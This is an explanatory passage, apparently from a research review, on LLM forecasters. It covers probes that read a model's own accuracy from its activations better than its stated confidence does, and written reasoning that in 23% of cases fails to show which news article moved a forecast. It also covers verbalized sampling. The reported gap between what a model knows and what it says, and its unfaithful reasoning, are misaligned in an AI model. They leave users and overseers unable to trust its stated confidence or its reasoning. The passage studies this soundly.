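Information missing from a model's stated forecast may still be present in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether the model's answer to a forecasting question would turn out to be right. They then compared each probe's probability with the model's stated confidence.

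| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | about 76% | about 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69% | 78% |

In Eternis-Forecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting, the probe halved the calibration error but was no more likely than the model's stated confidence to score a right answer above a wrong one. The stated confidence was on the wrong scale, and an ordinary calibration curve might have fixed it just as well.

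Probes also improved the ranking for the two GLM models, which had not had this forecast training. Some of the reasoning that the probes read already contained the answer or a probability, so the researchers repeated the comparison without those cases. The probe's advantage remained in GLM-4.5-Air, at 11 percentage points, but in GLM-4.7-Flash it fell to 5.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. GLM-4.5-Air therefore appears to contain information about its own accuracy that is missing from its stated confidence, and no correction of the stated number could recover it.

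A probe can supply it, but this requires thousands of resolved questions for training and access to the model's weights, which are not available for most commercial models. None of the three models studied was a base model, so the study does not show whether alignment created the gap between what a model represents and what it outputs.

Sarfati and colleagues also found a limit on what models can learn from each other's reasoning. They removed one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompt and looked at the 460 cases in which the model's forecast probability moved by more than five points. In 23% of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have between two runs of the same prompt. Another model reading that reasoning would have had little chance of noticing that the article mattered.

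### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' preference for typical text, also proposed a way to work around the loss of variety this preference causes. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks a model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability, rather than its single best answer. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it made the models' stories and jokes more varied.

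They did not test the method on forecasts of future events. It could help if it brought back an informative minority view. But the weight of each listed forecast is also a probability stated by an aligned model, so it may have the same distortions as the model's ordinary forecasts. A test would have to score both the weighted mean of the list and the average of the same number of ordinary runs against real outcomes.
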